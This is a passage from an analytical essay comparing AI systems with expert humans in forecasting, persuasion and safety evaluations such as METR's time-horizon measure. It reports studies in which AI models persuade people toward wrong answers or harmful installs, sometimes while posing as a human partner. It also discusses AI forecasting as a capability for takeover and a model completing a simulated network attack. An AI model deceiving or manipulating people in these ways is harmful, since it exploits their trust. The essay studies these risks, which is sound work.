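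"Statistically indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal". If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 per cent of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 per cent. So FRI could rule out neither equal accuracy nor a modest difference. FRI says the results fit parity better than AI being ahead.

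The largest caveat is the age of the human forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters made them once, on 21 July 2024, and that the AI systems have answered different questions since. To compare the two groups on market questions, FRI subtracts the market's Brier score from each forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on 57 questions where the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173, compared with −0.0220 for Cassi.

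This assumes that the market of 2026 is as easy to beat as the market of 2024. If the money and software added to prediction markets since then have made prices more accurate, the comparison understates the AI's skill. If the market did unusually badly on those 57 questions, the comparison also overstates the humans' skill. Nobody will know whether either is true until people and machines answer the same questions again. FRI has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 and says its current comparison grows less reliable over time.

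### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied in *Not So Fast* that the humans in this comparison had stopped forecasting two years earlier. They had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their answers as news comes in. The company cites randomised trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals. This is its best objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about trained teams, and ForecastBench hasn't tested one.

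It also criticizes the questions. One of FRI's examples of a market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. A sports database can help a great deal with that, but governments and companies usually need forecasts about situations with much less data.

Some AI systems may also have been copying market prices. FRI had found earlier that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast American interest-rate decisions as well as the market did, but relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 per cent while the market was in the low 90s, and the cut came. Their advantage was small, though. A market at 92 per cent would have had a squared error of 0.0064, compared with zero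 for the superforecasters, and the central bank makes only about eight such decisions a year.

Superforecasters had expected AI to take longer. In a survey that FRI published in February 2026, their median prediction for when AI would beat them on ForecastBench was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some added that an early AI win wouldn't mean much. One reason was that FRI tests many systems every two weeks, so eventually one will do well by luck.

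### The market price as a benchmark

Dominus checked how much of the results luck could explain. Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did reliably better after a correction for running 527 tests. About 90 entries were close enough to the market that their true advantage could be zero. Of these, Cassi's system and the superforecasters looked better than the market, but luck alone would produce roughly two such results.

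Other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before Dominus ran the analysis, so it is reasonable to look at these two results without the correction. The uncorrected p-values are 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters, which is fairly good evidence that both added information to the price. The corrected test also can't show that AI lacks a judgment that humans have, because the superforecasters fail it too.

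Dominus overstates the finding by describing it as nobody beating the price they were shown. Entrants saw a price from ten days before their forecasts were due, while the scoring uses the price on the due date, which reflects ten more days of news. Copying the older price would earn about 70.9 on ForecastBench's 100-point index, where always saying 50 per cent earns 50. In August 2026 the superforecasters scored 75.6, Cassi scored 76.6, and about a quarter of the leaderboard was above 70.9, though some of those entries may have been lucky.

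The price accounts for much of the weaker systems' apparent forecasting skill. FRI's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better just to copy it.

If neither the best humans nor the best machines can improve much on the market, they may all be near the floor, but the choice of questions could also explain it. Half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100. When an event has a 97 per cent chance, the floor is 0.029, and anyone who copies a price of 97 per cent reaches it. A test full of such questions will show little headroom even if there is plenty on harder ones. Dominus finds that the average forecaster does best against the market when the price is close to 50 per cent.

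Some AI developers have made a lot of money betting against market prices, including one who turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This doesn't contradict Dominus, because a gambler can choose to bet only where the price looks wrong, while ForecastBench scores an entrant on every question. It also doesn't show unusual foresight. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, points out that an AI can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week, while a person might need hours for each. When Alexander asked the developer whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, the developer said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money.

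### Pros and bots on the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. It hires ten professional forecasters, called Pros, and hides their answers so the bots can't copy them. It then combines the Pros' forecasts into one and does the same for the ten best bots, which it chooses by their results on other questions. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

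| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots showed no clear progress for a year and then nearly caught up. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the spring result, which rests on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The 95 per cent interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may have been slightly ahead or still clearly behind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result. If the teams had been equally good, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time.

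These contests answer several of Good Judgment's complaints, because the human forecasts are new and the comparison is between teams. But the Pros' team forecast is an average of separate forecasts, not the result of group discussion. Individual Pros have also kept more of their lead than the team has. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup that anyone can enter. In July 2026 its forecasters gave a 15 per cent chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, and a bot won it on 5 September. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 building the winning bot. It beat bots from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

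A Cup is weaker evidence than the contests with the Pros. It has only about fifty questions, and the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best. Points go to whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, which rewards a bot that updates its forecasts reliably. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups compares such placings to "exhibition results". The writer has seen that company's bot read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government files and follow Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. A human team could do both, but would rarely do so for one question out of fifty.

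Human forecasters also use AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, made people's forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. The Pros' scores may therefore reflect a good deal of help from AI. If so, matching the Pros is harder than matching unaided people, but their scores are also weaker evidence of what unaided people can do.

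### Thirty Kickstarter projects

AI has done much better than people in at least one live test outside politics. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), describes a contest to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a site where the public pays for products in advance. All the forecasters worked from anonymous summaries of about 500 words while the fundraising was still under way.

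Each AI model compared each pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. Together, 346 managers made the same comparisons, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all the projects. The measure was the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average result of guessing.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
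|---|---|---|
| Best AI model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Short summaries contained enough information for a model to get nearly four pairs in five right, so most of the managers' errors were avoidable. Someone who saw only the human results might have concluded that crowdfunding is mostly luck. Some of the investors' errors were probably avoidable too, but the gap between the best model, Gemini, and the best investor has a p-value of 0.063, and Csaszar and colleagues picked Gemini from nearly twenty models after seeing the results. Several other models did almost as well, which makes it less likely that Gemini was merely lucky.

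The format helped the models. They could consider each pair separately, while an investor had to rank 30 projects in one session without looking anything up. Each manager saw only six projects. None of these people was a superforecaster, so the contest can't show that trained teams fall short, but it is a reason not to treat the errors of experienced professionals as irreducible.

### Sport, films and wars

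Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues (2010) compared prediction markets with simple statistical models and got much less promising results. According to Astral Codex Ten, the markets' typical error was only about 3 per cent smaller than the models' for American football games and 6 per cent smaller for films' box-office takings. Reeves takes this as a sign that the models were already close to the best anyone could do, and that the remaining error was mostly due to chance.

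Alexander replies that these percentages depend on what one compares the market with. The simplest football model used only which team was playing at home. Adding the teams' past results reduced its error, and moving from there to the market reduced it further, by about half as much. For films, the supposedly simple model already used the number of screens that would show each film and how often people were searching for it online.

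Alexander also argues that sport is a bad guide to other events because its organisers work to make it unpredictable. Salary caps and drafts keep teams evenly matched, since few people would watch a sport in which the tallest player always won. Goel, Reeves and colleagues anticipated this objection and separately examined games between winning and losing teams. The typical error in those games was 13.0 points for the best market and 13.5 for the model that used past results, so the market's advantage was still small. But Alexander isn't convinced, and even a losing team in a league with salary caps is good enough to win fairly often.

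World politics has many questions that are much easier to predict than sports results, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. In sport, the market's Brier score was only 0.04 better than saying 50 per cent every time, while the Pros on Metaculus are 0.13 better. Alexander concludes that forecasters have already removed three times as much uncertainty from world events as they could if world events were as unpredictable as sport.

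That is enough to reject sport as a direct measure of the limit, but it doesn't show how much room for improvement remains. The Pros' score, 0.13 better than a coin toss, is about 0.12. If most of the questions were easy, the best achievable score could plausibly be 0.05, and the Pros could improve a lot. If many had nearly even odds, the best achievable score might be 0.11, which would leave them little room to improve.

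### Three guesses at the limit

Alexander therefore estimates the limit by analogy, on a scale based on Metaculus results. An average person scores about 0 on it, the Pros 35, and the best AI systems about 30. Samotsvety, a team of outstanding forecasters, scores between 40 and 50, and a perfect forecaster would score about 100. He makes three guesses about how far above the best humans an AI could get:

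1. **By as much as markets beat simple models.** He converts the gains that Goel, Reeves and colleagues found into Brier scores and then into his own scale, and gets 56. He doesn't show the conversion.
2. **By as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary superforecasters.** Samotsvety's own published record suggests a score of 50, which is 15 above the Pros, and another 15 makes 65.
3. **By as much as perfect chess play beats the best grandmasters.** He takes that gap to be three pawns, or about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. Three times the difference between Samotsvety and the Pros then brings him to roughly 85.

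He illustrates the scores with a hypothetical event that a market gives a 50 per cent chance and that then happens. On average, the three AIs would have given it 54, 56 and 62 per cent.

This sounds like very little, but the average hides most of what such an AI would know. Suppose the market rightly gives 50 per cent to a large number of events, and a well-calibrated AI can sort them into two equal groups, with chances of 64 and 36 per cent. Of the events that happen, 64 per cent come from the first group, so the AI's average forecast for them is 0.64 × 64 + 0.36 × 36, or about 54 per cent. The other two averages work in the same way:

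| Score | Average forecast if the event happens | Equivalent sorting | Brier score (market: 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 54% | 64% and 36% | 0.23 |
| 65 | 56% | 67% and 33% | 0.22 |
| 85 | 62% | 74% and 26% | 0.19 |

Improving even odds to nearly two to one would be very valuable to an investor or a general, and nearly three to one would be more valuable still. But even an AI that scored 85 would be wrong about a quarter of the time on these questions, making it far less reliable than the omniscient planners in some stories about AI takeover.

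The arithmetic behind the scores is rough, as Alexander says. He guessed some of the reference points and relied increasingly on AI for the calculations. The second and third guesses depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. One of his reviewers thought that score would be nearer 40 in messier conditions, which would reduce the second guess from 65 to 45 and make the third 55 (40 + 3 × 5). Alexander's third guess is 85, but with Samotsvety at 50 it should be 95 (50 + 3 × 15), so his number doesn't follow exactly from either score.

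A deeper problem is that all three methods assume there is room above the best humans and estimate its size by analogy. Someone who thinks trained teams are already at the limit will reject the analogies, and the calculation gives them no reason not to. It does show that a moderate amount of room would be valuable without being miraculous.

### A ceiling or a crossing point

In 2026, AI forecast about as well as the best humans. We would expect this at some point whether the best humans are already at the limit, in which case AI scores will stop at their level, or AI scores will keep rising past them, so the parity doesn't show which is true. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held so far, but the results would look much the same shortly before it failed.

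Alexander expects a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two. In July 2026 he put the best AI at about 31 on his scale and assumed it would gain 0.9 points a month, which would take it to about 42 a year later, well past the Pros. The bot team's small improvement on Metaculus between spring and summer is consistent with both a ceiling and steady progress, because a contest with around a hundred questions is too noisy to reveal a change of that size.

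A bot that relies on market prices and on articles by human experts may level off near human accuracy because it has little other information. Even a long plateau would therefore be evidence of a ceiling only if it included systems that form their forecasts independently.

Disagreement between equally good forecasters is more informative. When two people forecast the same event, the Brier score of their average forecast is always

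the average of their two scores − (difference between their forecasts)² ÷ 4.

If Pros and bots have equal Brier scores but typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging their forecasts would improve the score by 0.01. In that case, neither group could have been at the limit of what their combined information allows. In spring the Pros did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, according to Metaculus, so the two teams evidently gave different answers. Metaculus has both sets of forecasts and could calculate how much averaging them would improve the score. Close agreement wouldn't prove that the teams had reached the limit, since both might be making the same mistake.

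The contests also leave out conditional forecasting, the kind that matters most for danger. An AI planning to take power, or helping somebody else to, would need to predict what would happen if it did one thing rather than another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when FRI tried conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind superforecasters at this.

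FRI is studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on as many times as they like, which is impossible with a real election. If a city falls in 300 of 1,000 continuations, they know that its chance of falling was close to 30 per cent, and that no forecaster who saw only that saved position could average a Brier score much below 0.21. They could then compare people and machines with this limit as well as with each other. The result would apply to Freeciv, whose rules are far simpler than those of real politics, but it would show whether skilled humans tend to come close to the limit in a setting where it can be measured.

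## Whether AI persuades better than the best human persuaders

Persuasion is the other area where Narayanan and Kapoor expect trained humans to keep up with AI, at least when the aim is to get people to act against their own interest. It is easier to study than forecasting in one respect, because researchers can't rerun an election, but they can have thousands of people discuss the same subject with human and AI persuaders and see who changes more minds.

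*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of this kind, with four experiments and 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data, so they couldn't simply pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

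### Four experiments

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, such as raising the state pension age. Their score was the average of three ratings from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

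People sometimes change their answers just because they are asked twice. The study accounted for this with a control group, which chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is the difference between their participants' later scores and the control group's, adjusted for how much each person agreed at the start.

The human persuaders included random members of the public, "selected" members of the public, competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The selected members of the public were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm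 and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected members of the public | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

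The coached debaters were members of the original 56 who returned for the second experiment. They spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The last two leads in the table aren't quite comparable, because only the final one uses the AI's results from a single experiment. Calculated that way, the AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. But the debaters improved by only 1.0 point, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have helped them at all.

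In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and its donors gave about 13 pence more each.

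### A narrow human spread

Group averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

These individual estimates are less precise than they sound. A debater had only about 20 conversations in each experiment, and opinions shift for many reasons, so one person's raw average is mostly noise. The statistical model therefore pulls each result towards the average for that person's group, roughly like this:

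estimate = group average + w × (own result − group average), where w = s² ÷ (s² + e²).

Here s is the spread of true skill within the group, which the researchers put at about 0.7 points for debaters, and e is the typical error in one person's result. If e were 4.5 points, w would be about 0.02, and a debater who scored 10 points above the group's average would be estimated to be only about a quarter of a point better than average. That is why the best estimate, 9.9, is hardly higher than the coached debaters' average.

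The experiments are therefore better evidence that nobody stood out than that any particular debater is worse than the AI. Without the correction, three of the 318 individual results were significantly higher than the AI's. If everyone had been exactly as good as the AI, chance would have produced about 16 such results.

Skill evidently varied little within each group, and even coached debaters were only about twice as persuasive as random members of the public. In sprinting, when the top performers' results are close together, that is evidence of a limit. Someone who saw only the human results might have reasoned the same way and put the limit for a short typed conversation at about 10 points. The AI scored 13.9, so that estimate would have been at least 4 points too low. The human results were close together because of a limit specific to humans, and the limit of the task itself may be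 well above the AI's score too.

Hackenburg and colleagues calculate that another person from any of these groups would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of being more persuasive than the AI. The estimate assumes that skill follows a bell curve, so it could miss a very rare talent. It is also weak evidence about people who would never join such a group, such as a successful cult leader.

### An AI that has to write at human speed

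The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote and how quickly. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. In the second experiment, the researchers made one version of the AI write about 55 words at a time and wait about 92 seconds before replying. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

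The AI could write more at full speed, and so make more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, but only about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent, so inaccurate claims seem to have helped as well.

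The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies they made four or five. They still did as well as the slowed-down AI, which made 12, so each of their claims may have been more persuasive.

The tie supports the view that the best humans are already near the limit of persuasion. With the same time and number of words, the AI was no better at choosing what to say than a well-prepared debater. This could be because debaters already make nearly the best possible use of 55 words, or because much better use is possible and the AI hadn't yet achieved it. The AI was also told to concentrate on giving information, and a different approach might suit short messages better.

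But the result also counts against part of the case for a human ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor say that speed is irrelevant in most areas, yet here it decided who was more persuasive, even though a conversation about pensions is very different from a game of chess. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, much more slowly than most people read, so their participants spent much of the conversation waiting.

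Anyone using an AI to persuade people has no reason to slow it down. The best humans may therefore be close to the limit of how persuasive a 55-word message can be, but well below that limit for a 14-minute conversation. The conversation is the more relevant task for judging danger.

Simple tools might have helped the humans catch up. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and they didn't let human persuaders type while waiting for a reply. Otherwise, a debater with a file of prepared arguments could have sent 300 words at once. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows humans simple tools, and pasting surely counts as one. Speaking would help too, since people talk at around 150 words a minute, more than four times as fast as the debaters typed.

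### Strangers in a paid chat

The human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and they couldn't see or hear each other. Someone whose advice a person already trusts might be far more persuasive than a champion debater, and a con artist may spend months earning that trust. Rapport may also matter more face to face, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

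The researchers also paid participants about £12 an hour, which gave them a reason to keep reading. Outside an experiment, an AI first has to get a stranger's attention, and a series of 300-word messages may not be the best way to keep it.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the proposals again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much of it they gave.

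This fading makes it harder to win an election with one conversation months earlier. It protects people much less when the persuader asks for something on the spot, as a scammer usually does. An AI could also talk to the same person every week, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

### From opinions to costly acts

These experiments mostly don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. They had already discounted an experiment with a £20 donation, and participants in these experiments could give at most £1. People give up nothing when they change their minds about the pension age.

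A persuader who is good at changing opinions may not be equally good at getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which AI models talked to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

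The approaches that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. In the second experiment, instructing the AI to give plenty of information about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. An approach that combined several strategies increased them by 23.7 points.

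Opinions and acts could still be related. With only 15 combinations, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The strategies also differed fairly little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. The AI was mostly getting sympathisers to do something they had no objection to. But an employee would normally have strong objections if a chatbot urged them to sabotage a waterworks.

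If extra information does little to make people act, the AI's advantage in throughput may matter less for actions that require sacrifice than for opinions. The donation experiment is some evidence against this, because the AI had a large lead there too. But that AI gave information specifically about what a donation would achieve, and nobody tested it at human speed.

People can also act against their own interest either unknowingly or knowingly. The victim of an investment fraud usually expects to get richer, so the swindler only has to deceive them about the facts. Someone who knowingly wrecks their own workplace has to accept the harm to themselves or stop caring about it. The available experiments are closer to the fraud case.

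Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers in a quiz with two options per question. A human or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. When the persuader recommended the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7 per cent of the time with Claude and 35.4 per cent with a human.

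Some people would have chosen the wrong answer without any persuasion, so these figures overstate how many the persuaders misled. The 10-point difference is still a fair measure of Claude's lead, and following its advice cost people money. But the human persuaders were ordinary online participants, not experts. Unlike the humans, Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, which would be a handicap in a long fraud.

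Participants also had little money at stake in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The study compared conversations with the AI model Gemini 3 Pro with one-sided information cards. Gemini made people significantly more likely to stake a small bonus on an investment plan, but not significantly more likely to give up part of a bonus to try a food supplement or to support a campaign group. The study didn't test human persuaders, so it can't show whether they would have done better than Gemini.

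Even the investment wasn't clearly against anyone's interest. Participants believed that their stake, about a dollar in the American version, might double, stay the same or halve. If those outcomes were equally likely, investing would have earned them 17 per cent on average.

The experiment most like a real fraud had only 22 participants. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), they exchanged messages for a week with two partners, without being told that one was an AI. Each partner then asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded about ten of them (46 per cent) and the human partner about four (18 per cent). The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, not experienced fraudsters, and the two partners recommended different apps. Installing an app is a much smaller step than handing over savings, and Gressel and colleagues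 warn against using the 46 per cent figure to predict financial losses.

Across the comparisons with humans, the AI did about 1.3 to 3.2 times as well as the relevant human group. Nobody knows whether a similar ratio would hold for persuasion that leads to serious harm. If it did, and the best con artist could persuade one stranger in a thousand to sabotage a waterworks, an AI might persuade one to three in a thousand. The danger would then come mainly from how many strangers the AI could talk to.

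Researchers can't ethically run the decisive experiment, because they would have to persuade people to do themselves real harm. Records of fraud could partly take its place. If banks or the police could tell which swindles an AI had carried out, they could compare the share of targets who paid in those swindles with the share who paid in swindles by experienced humans. A much higher share for the AI would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

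## How safety tests use human performance

The persuasion experiments compared AI with people to find out which was better. Safety testers also use human performance as a unit of measurement. This makes results easier to understand, because most readers can imagine a task that takes a programmer two hours, while a benchmark score of 61 means little to them. METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, built the best-known measure of this kind.

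### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined an AI's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the AI completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to measure it:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark as passed or failed.
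2. Skilled people do each task as fast as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4).
3. The AI tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time.
4. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

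If p is the AI's chance of success and t is the human time in minutes, the curve is

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t).

METR estimates a and b from the AI's results. Suppose they come out at 4.79 and 0.693. The AI's odds of success then halve whenever the human time doubles:

| Human time | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
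| 8 hours | 20% |
| 18 hours | 10% |

This AI has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of only 30 minutes.

The two hours measure how hard the task is, not how long the AI works on it. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. The people METR times have about five years' experience on average, but they start each task with no background on the project, as a freelancer would. Someone who already knew the project would probably finish sooner.

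A 50 per cent success rate may be too strict a standard for judging danger, even though it is too low for most jobs. An attacker who can easily try again might accept one success in ten, and at that rate the AI in the example can do 18-hour tasks. The benefit of retrying is limited, though, because an AI tends to get the same result each time it attempts a given task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

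### Where the unit gives out

By METR's time-horizon measure, GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks in February 2026. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus ran from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a time horizon precisely, METR needs tasks that the AI fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus solved some of the hardest of METR's tasks.

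METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, so solving one more would raise an AI's success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

Longer tasks would help, but if a task takes a person a year, METR has to either pay several people to work on it for a year or guess how long it takes. If no human can do a task, testers can still measure how often an AI succeeds at it, as long as they can recognise a correct answer, for example by having a computer check a mathematical proof. But they can't express the result in hours of human work, because they have no human time to record.

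In November 2026, METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that require judgment. In one of the judgment tasks, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Here people judge the AI's work and don't have to be timed. This method could work even for some tasks beyond human ability, since people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have done.

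The unit is also uneven at shorter lengths. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether tasks that take people weeks include another range of about equal difficulty, so it is risky to extend the trend that far.

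How long a task takes people predicts fairly well how hard METR's software tasks are for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite other research in which it was a poor predictor for understanding videos and for a broad range of paid work. So we can't assume that an AI with a two-hour horizon in programming could also do two hours' worth of human work on planning a kidnapping.

### How good the human measurements are

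Typically only about four people attempted each of METR's tasks. METR had no valid human completion time for 29 per cent of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

METR also leaves failed attempts out of the average. Suppose two people finish a task in an hour and two others give up after three hours. METR records it as a one-hour task, though it is harder than one that all four finish in an hour. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failures raises AI horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. METR thinks another error makes its recorded times too long, because its contractors know less about each task than professionals know about similar work in their own jobs, but nobody has shown that the two errors cancel out.

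The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every human time is 40 per cent too short, every horizon is too short by the same proportion, and the doubling time stays the same. This would not hold if METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls the people METR timed an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of the researchers' peers.

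Other tests have similar problems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses an AI system that correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5 per cent of 304 difficult medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20 per cent. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them use a search engine or consult colleagues. Their score shows how generalists do alone and from memory, which is a poor way to diagnose difficult cases.

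A human score also depends on which mistakes researchers count. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 65 per cent, or 74 per cent after the researchers discounted mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. An AI that scored 70 per cent would beat the first figure but not the second. A human baseline can also go out of date, as the superforecasters' predictions from 2024 in ForecastBench may have done.

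Whether AI or humans score higher can depend on the time limit. In one set of AI research tasks, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the AI. Those agents are old now, but testing at only one of these time limits would have been misleading even then.

### A simulated attack and a laboratory trial

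The UK AI Security Institute tests whether AI can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. It reports how often each model finishes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in results the institute published in April 2026.

The 20-hour figure only gives readers an idea of the size of the job. If the right figure were 10 or 40 hours, the model would still have finished three times out of ten, whereas an error in METR's human times changes the time horizon calculated from them. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the result is better evidence about weakly protected companies than about well-guarded ones.

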